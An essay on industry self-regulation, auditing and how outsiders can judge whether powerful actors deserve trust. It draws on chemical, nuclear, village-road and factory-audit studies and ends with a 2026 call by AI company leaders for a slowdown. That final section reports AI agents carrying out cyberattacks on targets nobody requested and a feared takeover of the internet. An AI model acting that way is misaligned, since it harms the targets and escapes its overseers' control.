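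In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme included more than 100 management practices but let members set their own targets. For example, the pollution code required ongoing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

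In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports the US government requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

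Members were dirtier than comparable companies, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined because membership made them look like the clean companies.

The evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement is weaker. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, though this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. But the researchers found no sign with either method that the programme helped. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental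 Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists reductions since 2017, such as a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants, but such figures are little evidence of the programme's effect without a comparison with companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later used different methods and found a less favourable result. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants.

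The same researchers found that the programme did reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level and a second method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents.

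They explain the difference between accident prevention and pollution control by what each was worth to the companies. An accident can destroy a plant and raise its owner's insurance and legal costs, and much of prevention is getting senior managers to pay attention. Workers want to avoid accidents too. Cutting pollution often means buying expensive equipment, and since the law didn't restrict several of the pollutants, most of the benefit went to other people.

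The association also benefited from the programme. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. King and Lenox had warned that chemical companies could protect their shared reputation by changing what people thought of them without changing much else, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch lose their living if the fish run out.

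### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its board consists of the chief executives of the companies it inspects, which sounds like a recipe for leniency. But the regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

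*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry. It monitors data from every plant and sends teams to inspect and grade them. It can take a complaint up to a company's board and press for changes in leadership, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed a problem. Its grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

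Reactors became more reliable. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 American reactors. The average time a reactor ran before something stopped it rose from 26 days in 1976–1979 to 53 days in 1986–1991. Longer runs matter for safety because most unplanned stops begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts great strain on the equipment. Most of the fall in risk came at plants that had started with poor records, the kind of plant with which the chemical industry's programme seems to have failed.

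However, the government also tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, and David and colleagues could not separate the government's influence from INPO's. Every company with a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members for comparison. INPO also keeps its reports on plants confidential, and much of the praise for it comes from people in the industry. The case for INPO is therefore good but less rigorous than the case against Responsible Care.

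### What made the difference

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **What a member loses by doing badly** | A lot after an accident, little from routine pollution | Expensive shutdowns, and after a serious accident perhaps the whole industry's future |
| **Who checks** | The member itself | INPO staff and experts from other plants |
| **What happens to a poor performer** | Gentle pressure | Bad grades, dearer insurance and possible attention from the regulator |
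| **Number of members** | 130 to 160 | About 27 |

Comparing two programmes can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the studies of Responsible Care suggest that members' own stake in the result mattered a great deal. The programme covered both accidents and pollution, with the same weak checks, and only accidents seem to have fallen. Nuclear companies had an even larger stake. Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and every company knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

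Outside checks help less than they seem to. King and Lenox hoped that they would fix Responsible Care, which made independent certification compulsory in 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that an auditor can certify only that a company has met the program's standards, which had never specified how clean a plant should be.

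Checks also need consequences for those who fail them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's view that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition, so a careful company had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one.

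These conditions may not last. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new kinds of reactor belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Several others said they might join something later, and an adviser to one of them thought it was too early to commit. An accident at any of their reactors could still damage the whole industry, as Place argues, but a start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose than a company that owns ten.

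Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which developed under a regulator that companies had good reason to fear.

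## Should the powerful be treated as if they could not be trusted?

The US nuclear regulator plans to inspect plants less often because their owners have a strong safety culture, though one could equally argue that the inspections are the reason for that culture. Since the eighteenth century, many political thinkers have wanted checks on powerful people whether or not they seem trustworthy. Critics reply that suspicion makes decent people behave worse. Economists have tested the case for checks mostly with large field trials, and the critics' claim mostly with small laboratory games.

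### Why power weakens encapsulated interest

Encapsulated interest depends on the trusted party valuing "the continuation of our relationship" (Hardin, quoted by InterPARES Trust). A powerful actor may value that continuation very little.

Suppose a cheesemaker earns £60,000 a year by selling to a supermarket chain. The chain makes £5,000 a year on her cheese and could make £4,500 on another supplier's, so keeping her is worth only £500 a year to the chain. If it demands a yearly "marketing contribution" of £2,000, she will probably pay, because leaving would cost her far more.

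Suppose the chain makes the same demand of 300 cheesemakers. It gains £2,000 from each one who stays and loses £500 on each one who leaves, so it profits unless at least four in five leave. But if the cheesemakers formed an association that could keep replacements away, each departure would cost the chain the full £5,000, and the demand would stop being profitable once two in seven had left. People who depend on a powerful actor can restore some of its incentive to treat them well by organising or by finding someone else to deal with.

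A relationship that works well can also suffer when one side grows stronger. In *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution*, Farrell and Knight (2003) suggest that changes in power among firms in industrial districts, where many small firms cooperate closely in production, in turn affect trust and cooperation.

Some scholars think that trust of Hardin's kind is only knowledge and power. Farrell replies in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that people often have power over others, or know where their interests lie, without trust resulting. The supermarket can be confident that the cheesemaker will pay, but that confidence isn't trust, and she has no similar power over the supermarket.

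Powerful actors are also often remote from the people they affect. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, Alfano and Huijts describe several motives for responding to people who depend on you, including goodwill, solidarity and concern for your reputation. People build up goodwill by laughing, singing or suffering together. Reputation works well in small communities because gossip spreads easily. Alfano and Huijts cite research on communication networks in which nearly everyone hears a message even if each person has only a 60 to 80 per cent chance of passing it on. Over longer chains, the information becomes less reliable. The directors of a supermarket chain have never met the cheesemaker and may never hear about her difficulties. Alfano and Huijts conclude that large institutions need other ways to establish trust.

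### Does power change people?

Psychologists have asked whether power also changes the character of those who hold it. In many experiments, they asked students to remember a time when they had power over someone. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that students who did this became worse at judging how a message would look to someone who knew less than they did. The effect was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the experiment was small. About ten years later, a group of laboratories repeated it with some 3,000 people in a project called Many Labs 3 and found almost no effect.

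Experiments that give people real power over money are more convincing. In a 2015 study of 478 people, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could enrich themselves by making the group as a whole poorer, and they did so more often when they had more followers and when the rules gave them more options. In a further experiment with 240 people, participants who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse over time.

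The effect may not be the same for everyone. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, but not if it mattered a lot. That study was fairly small too, and none of these experiments is much like running a ministry or a large company for ten years. The evidence that power corrupts character is suggestive at best. The cheesemaker's problem doesn't depend on whether power corrupts, since the chain can profit by exploiting her even if promotion hasn't made its managers any worse.

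### Designing for knaves

Hume thought that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be "a knave" who cares only about his private interest, though he did not believe this of most people. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) quotes his admission that it seems strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact".

Hume explained that people are more honest in private life than in public life. Concern for their honour restrains them when they act alone, but much less in a group, because a man who advances his party's interests can count on its approval. Farrant and Paganelli put this in economic terms. A carpenter who cheats a customer suffers all the damage to his reputation. If he cheats as one member of a group of *n* people, he suffers only about 1/*n* of the damage, and outsiders may not be able to tell who was responsible. A company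 with 10,000 employees has this problem at least as badly as the political parties Hume had in mind.

Another argument for assuming the worst is that rules that rely on honesty can fail disastrously if the powerful turn out to be dishonest, whereas restraints on people who turn out to be honest are only unnecessary or somewhat inefficient. Someone who doesn't know which kind of people will hold power therefore has reason to risk the smaller harm. The saver who refused a probably honest fund manager reasoned in the same way.

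James Madison used similar reasoning to defend the proposed US constitution in *Federalist* 51, an essay published in 1788. He thought elections were the main control on a government, but that experience had shown the need for extra precautions. The constitution divided power among separate branches and gave the people in each one the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who resists a president only to protect his own influence may still protect the public.

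Hume had gone further and found a use for corruption. The House of Commons was strong enough to take over the whole British government, but the Crown could reward individual members for voting its way. Their greed kept the House's collective ambition in check. Farrant and Paganelli contrast Hume with the economist James Buchanan, who wanted constitutional rules to restrain selfish politicians. They argue that Buchanan tacitly assumed unselfish people would write and enforce those rules.

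Their criticism applies to most proposals for controlling powerful actors. If a company might be a knave, so might its auditor, its regulator, and the politicians who appoint the regulator. Hume's solution is to give each of them a selfish reason to oppose the others, but this works only while they are roughly matched in strength and none can buy or outlast the rest.

Jeremy Bentham wanted legislatures to do their business in the open, which he called publicity. He agreed with critics who said this was a system of distrust. In his view, "every good political institution is founded upon this base", and nobody deserves distrust more than people who have great authority and great temptations to abuse it. He also thought publicity helped honest officials, since people suspect whatever is hidden from them.

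Hardin saw distrust of government as central to the liberal tradition of Locke, Hume and Madison. In *The Hidden Fabric Of Trust*, Pimenta (2025) traces how liberalism turned a general mood of suspicion into a foundation for social order. Hardin thought that citizens can rarely trust a government in his sense, because they can't know enough about thousands of officials and have no continuing relationship with most of them, though they may still find it reliable. *Trustworthy Government* concludes that "we do not want to rely on trust when dealing with government", and recommends relying on institutions that make officials act in the public's interest.

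Treating people as if they could not be trusted is compatible with believing that most of them can be, and it does not mean accusing anyone. A bank that requires two signatures on large transfers applies the rule even to its most honest employees, and most of them don't take it personally.

### When control backfires

Some people take distrust personally. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one player received 120 points and decided how many to give to a second player, who received twice the number given. The second player could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

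| Minimum the second player could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 17 | 25 |

Weak control backfired. It stopped people giving nothing, but many who would have given generously gave much less, and some said the minimum felt like a sign of distrust. The 20-point minimum was high enough to more than offset this. In four later repetitions of the weaker versions, with 476 people in all, control still annoyed people, but usually not enough to make it a bad choice.

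Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found something similar in a version of the trust game published in 2003. Some senders could threaten to fine a receiver who returned less than they asked for. Receivers returned about 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fines were possible, 48 per cent when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and only 30 per cent when the sender made the threat. A sender needs to get back a third of the tripled money to break even, so those who made threats generally lost money. Receivers seem to have taken the choice not to threaten a fine as a sign of trust.

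The best-known field experiment, published by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, covered ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres began fining parents about $3 for arriving more than ten minutes late to collect their children. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, and came to see lateness as something they could buy. If so, a badly designed penalty can do lasting harm, though a fine of $100 would probably have made parents arrive on time.

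Economists call it crowding out when a new incentive weakens a motive that people already had. How much it matters depends on how many people had that motive. Suppose that 90 of 100 officials behave well without supervision. A new check stops half of the other ten from cheating, but discourages one in ten of the honest officials from making an effort. Five officials improve and nine get worse. If only 50 had been honest to begin with, 25 would improve and five would get worse.

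The amount of damage each kind of official does also matters. In the first case, the check is still worth having if a cheat does more than 1.8 times as much damage as an honest official who has lost motivation. A dishonest finance minister can do thousands of times as much damage as an honest but unmotivated one, so crowding out is a weaker objection to checks on the very powerful than to checks on clerks.

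### Checks that leave room for good motives

Pettit, who explained how trust can appeal to people's wish to be well thought of, has objected to designing institutions as if officials were knaves. He thinks most officials usually act for ordinary decent reasons and consider their own advantage only when something draws their attention to it. Heavy penalties do that, and they also imply that nobody expects officials to be decent. People who feel accused may protect colleagues who deserve punishment.

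Pettit's alternative starts from the people who already comply. An institution should first choose its officials carefully and remove opportunities for abuse. It should then use sanctions that support decent people's reasons for behaving well, such as public credit for good work, and reserve severe penalties for the few who need them. The scheme is attractive for judges or civil servants, but it relies on telling decent officials from knaves at some point. The public may not discover that a powerful actor is a knave until he has done irreparable harm.

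O'Neill objects to the way many institutions check on people, but does not want to abolish checks. She says accountability should give people a reason to be trustworthy and give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. Many systems fail to do one or both. Schools that must meet exam targets may damage the education the exams are supposed to measure, and hospital staff with forms to complete end up "watching the boxes and not the patient". Many patients can't understand the consent forms that doctors ask them to sign. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient would probably have learned more from a simple, honest explanation.

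O'Neill points out that trust mostly fell during the twenty or thirty years in which Britain and other countries were strengthening accountability. Greater openness may have uncovered more misconduct, so the decline doesn't show that accountability reduced trust. But it gives little support to the promise that more reporting will restore public confidence. O'Neill calls for "more intelligent accountability", which would give non-experts evidence they can use and would not distract professionals from their main work. She rejects reserving serious audits for experts and offering everyone else public relations.

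### Audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether government audits reduced theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. A project normally had about a 4 per cent chance of being audited. Before building started, officials in some randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. After the roads were built, engineers dug samples from each one to measure how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had actually cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent.

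About 28 per cent of the spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, and 19 per cent in villages with one. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated reduction ranges from about five to nine percentage points, and the smallest of these estimates is not statistically significant. Olken estimates that the audits had a net benefit of about $250 per village, mostly from roads that would last longer.

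Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site.

Even when an audit was certain, a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. However, they read out their findings at public meetings. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6 per cent, which suggests that voters could punish misconduct even when there was too little evidence for the courts to do so.

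The auditors didn't check who worked on the roads, and the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work there in audited villages than in others. One would expect knaves to find another way to benefit like this, though Olken notes that officials worried about an audit may also have hired relatives because they could rely on them.

He also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials explained their spending, but had little effect on how much money went missing overall. Anonymous comment forms worked only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did it, they seem to have favoured their supporters.

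Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the same data in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the audits had discouraged the villagers. Their analysis combined villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms.

| Share of spending missing | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30% | 19% |
| Invitations through schools | 21% | 20% |

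On their own, villagers did almost as well as the government's auditors, at a much lower cost. But where an audit was certain, inviting villagers to meetings made no difference. They attended fewer meetings, spoke less, and raised fewer concerns about corruption, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with it. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison splits a fairly small sample into smaller groups.

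The laboratory experiments found that controlling people can weaken their motivation. In Indonesia, control seems to have weakened the motivation of the villagers who were watching the officials. If the government later withdrew its auditors, the villagers might not return to the meetings at once, and officials could go unwatched for a while.

### Auditors who worked for the factories

A check is unreliable if the checker has a reason to lie. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years running. The regulator could ban them for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies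 do in financial auditing and could do with auditors of AI systems.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but independent engineers who measured the same factories found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

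The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system at about half of the 473 factories in the study, which they chose at random. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

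Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new one. The improvement therefore can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the trial, because the same firms reported more truthfully when they had a financial incentive to do so.

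Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator punished those factories most severely, sometimes by having their electricity cut off, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

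Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argue that some would have failed alone. Repeat measurements, for example, do little good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. Paying for accuracy seems to have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when those payments began.

There was no obvious sign of crowding out. If anything, auditors whose work had recently been checked under the new system also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old one, probably because they began to expect checks there too. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator took part in the study from the start, and the findings led to clear recommendations for improving audits.

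### From people to organisations

The laboratory experiments and the field trials don't really contradict each other. In the laboratory, many people were willing to be generous to a stranger, and a small restriction offended them. In Gujarat, auditors were already lying routinely, so closer supervision had little honesty to undermine. Falk and Kosfeld's own results show that strong control can work even where weak control backfires.

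The findings about hurt feelings apply least directly to organisations. A company can't feel insulted by an inspection, and its shareholders lose money if it responds by working less carefully. But its employees can feel insulted, and its safety may depend on an engineer who stays late to check something nobody will ask about. An inspector who makes her fill in forms all day could do harm. One way to limit this harm is to control the organisation's incentives closely but leave its professionals some discretion over how they work. The Gujarat trial did this by changing who paid for the audits and leaving the auditors' methods alone.

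The day-care result applies to companies more easily, because it doesn't depend on hurt feelings. A company that would save £10 million by breaking a rule may treat a £1 million fine as the price of doing so. It is probably even more likely than a parent to make that calculation, since it employs people to do so. Regulators should therefore avoid small fines for serious harms, or forbid the conduct and enforce the ban in some other way.

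The officials Olken studied worked in small teams in villages where people knew one another, and his experiment was too short to show what happens when the same auditors keep coming back. He warns that villages might learn to bribe those auditors. That danger is greater with a large company, which can offer an inspector a well-paid job as well as a bribe. Large organisations can also move misconduct to wherever nobody is checking, much as the village officials may have done when they hired their relatives.

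The Gujarat trial is the better guide to companies, because both the auditors and the audited were businesses, and the trial changed what they stood to gain. But the factories were small or medium-sized, each with a reported capital investment of less than about $2 million, and the regulator could shut them down. Engineers could also measure the pollution with standard equipment. A company that employs most of a region's voters, or whose products the government can't do without, has much less to fear from a damaging report, even if the auditor is honest.

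## What evidence shows where an actor's interests lie?

Outside checks may do little to restrain a company that a government can't do without, so a lot depends on what the company would do if nobody checked. Its managers may know, but everyone else has to work it out from what the company says and does. This is difficult because an actor that wants to serve the public often behaves just like one that only wants a reputation for doing so.

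### Comparing two explanations

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is either mission-led (it would give up a good deal of profit to protect the public) or profit-led (it would protect the public only when that is profitable). She has no idea which, so she starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance.

The company then publishes a frank report on the dangers of its product. She thinks a mission-led company would be 80 per cent likely to do this, and a profit-led one 60 per cent likely, since the report is good publicity. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 80 mission-led and 60 profit-led would publish. The chance that this one is mission-led is therefore 80 in 140, or 57 per cent, so she has learned very little from the report.

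Suppose the company had instead withdrawn its best-selling product because of a danger nobody else had noticed. If 60 per cent of mission-led companies would do that and only 10 per cent of profit-led ones, the chance that this company is mission-led rises to 60 in 70, or about 86 per cent. The withdrawal is much better evidence than the report, even though fewer mission-led companies would do it.

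This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if mission-led ÷ probability if profit-led).

The withdrawal multiplies the odds by six. Someone who had put the chance at only 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, would raise it to 40 per cent, or odds of 6 to 9. Two sensible people who start with different estimates can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an act is and still disagree about the company.

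Several weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent acts, each as informative as the report, would together raise the chance from 50 to 81 per cent. But a company that publishes one report for publicity will probably publish the other four for the same reason, so those four add almost nothing.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company. The method is useful mainly because it makes people ask what a profit-led company would have done. A good company and a greedy one would often do the same thing, but admirers tend to ask only whether a good company would do it, and critics only whether a greedy one would.

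### When talk is informative

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are free to make and don't bind the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use an example to explain why such statements are sometimes believable. A firm wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be bored in the easy job or overwhelmed in the hard one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can ask her. But if the hard job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm learns nothing by asking.

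In most cases, an actor's interests partly conflict with the public's. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still be informative, but only by being vague.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new product is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public thinks every figure is equally likely. The company wants the public to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, but not much lower, because careless customers would cause accidents that hurt its business. If it announced specific figures, it would subtract 10, the public would learn to add 10 back, and the company would start subtracting 20.

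A company that wants people to believe its product's risk figure is 10 points lower than it is can still credibly say "low" when the figure is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The public will take "low" to mean about 35 and "high" to mean about 85. If the true figure is 80, the company would like people to believe 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it does best by telling the truth. A company that wanted to understate the figure by only 5 points could credibly use three categories, while one that wanted to understate it by 25 or more could say nothing informative. Even when the first company honestly says "low", the product may be fairly dangerous, because "low" covers every figure up to 70.

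A company's claim to care about the public is weak evidence that it does, because companies that don't care also want people to believe they do. Similarly, in Farrell and Rabin's example, when the hard job pays better, Sally has reason to say she is suited to it whether or not she is. Farrell and Rabin also mention experiments suggesting that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying, so such claims may have some value as evidence. They recommend taking words in their usual sense and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

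### When an act is informative

An act can be more informative than a statement if it is harder or more expensive for one kind of actor than for the other. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s using the example of education. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that employers can't see how able a worker is, but they can see her degree. If able workers find studying easier, they may study enough that less able workers don't find it worthwhile to copy them. A warranty works the same way, because it costs a company little if its products rarely break.

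A signal therefore separates committed actors from uncommitted ones when only the committed ones gain enough from being believed to make sending it worthwhile. Even an expensive signal can fail to do this. An advertising campaign about safety costs both kinds of company the same, so if it is worthwhile for one, it may well be worthwhile for the other.

Suppose a company can let outside inspectors delay its products. A mission-led company would have held back most of the unsafe ones anyway, so the inspectors would cost it only $20 million a year, compared with $100 million for a profit-led company. What outsiders learn from the company's choice depends on how much it gains if they believe it is mission-led.

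| Yearly gain from being believed | Mission-led company | Profit-led company | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Keeps inspectors out | Keeps inspectors out | Nothing |
| $60 million | Lets inspectors in | Keeps inspectors out | Which kind of company it is |
| $150 million | Lets inspectors in | Lets inspectors in | Nothing |

The signal fails in the last row because trust is worth so much that a profit-led company gains by faking trustworthiness. The inspectors may still make the products safer, which is a good reason to want them even if they don't show where a company's interests lie. The mission-led company could distinguish itself again with a more drastic step, such as giving the inspectors enough power to triple the costs, to $60 million for itself and $300 million for a profit-led company. But there may be a limit to how far any company can go. If the most drastic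 step available costs a profit-led company $100 million, no signal can separate the two once the gain from being trusted exceeds that amount.

An act that was good evidence about a small company may be poor evidence about the same company ten years later, when investors, governments and millions of customers reward it for seeming responsible.

### Tests of conduct

How much an act reveals about an actor's interests depends on what the actor gave up, minus what it got in return. The chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement gained some favourable coverage and gave up nothing that Bebchuk and Tallarita could find. The size of the sacrifice relative to the actor's resources also matters. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, spending $10 million on a safety institute takes only 0.1% of its annual earnings.

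An actor's conduct is better evidence of its interests when nobody seemed likely to observe it, because a wish for a good reputation can't explain it. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the deception, which the laboratory results had hidden. Outsiders rarely see such conduct when it happens, but they can learn about it later from surprise inspections, court documents and former employees.

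Honest companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, and the timing helps to show whether a company had such reasons. If a company drops a safety rule just before it would have delayed a major product, the outsider might think that 30 per cent of mission-led companies and 80 per cent of profit-led ones would have done the same. Her estimate of the probability that the company is mission-led would then fall from 50 to 27 per cent. It would hardly change if the rule had placed no burden on the company. She should also check whether the company strengthens rules, even when doing so is expensive, since a company that learns from experience ought to find some of its rules too weak.

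Lobbying is worth comparing with public statements because a company can tell voters that it supports regulation while telling legislators which clauses it would like to remove. It can also leave unpopular requests to its trade association, as oil companies could with the American Petroleum Institute. A company that really supports a law should be willing to support the expensive clauses in private and to contradict its trade association when necessary.

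How a company treats critics and whistleblowers is some evidence of what it expects them to say. Any company may resent unfair criticism, but silencing people who notice mistakes hurts a company that wants to find them and helps one with a lot to hide. A company with either motive might answer a critic, but threatening to sue her, or making departing employees promise never to criticise the company, is harder to explain if it wants to hear about problems. Such promises also make silence uninformative, because outsiders can't tell whether former employees have no complaints or can't risk voicing them.

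### Bootleggers and Baptists

These tests are hardest to apply when an actor's principles and profits favour the same thing. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle noticed how often this happens. He expected companies to oppose expensive rules, but some feared losing them.

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle gave the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that the two groups need each other, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and the bootleggers help fund the political effort.

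One of his examples is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations meant to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the price of wood rose sharply. The company employed biologists to look for owls on other people's land, and its profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose by 81 per cent to $86.6 million.

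Weyerhaeuser's support for protecting owls is, by itself, almost no evidence of whether it cared about them. The company's profits also don't show that the restrictions were bad for owls. Whether a rule is good is a separate question from whether its supporters are unselfish, but people who expose a supporter's self-interest often write as if they had also shown that the rule is bad.

The details of a rule can distinguish the two motives even when the general principle can't. Yandle points out that bootleggers would not have supported a ban on Sunday *drinking*, because they wanted less competition, not less alcohol. He suggests looking for clauses that exempt existing businesses, are stricter for newcomers, or require a particular technology instead of a result. In 1977, for example, Congress made new coal-fired power stations install expensive equipment to clean their smoke, even if they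 burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did the producers of dirty coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner mines.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development of their most powerful systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

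He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within nine hours.

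Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes Amodei's proposal as endorsing a "potential pause", but the proposal was milder. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

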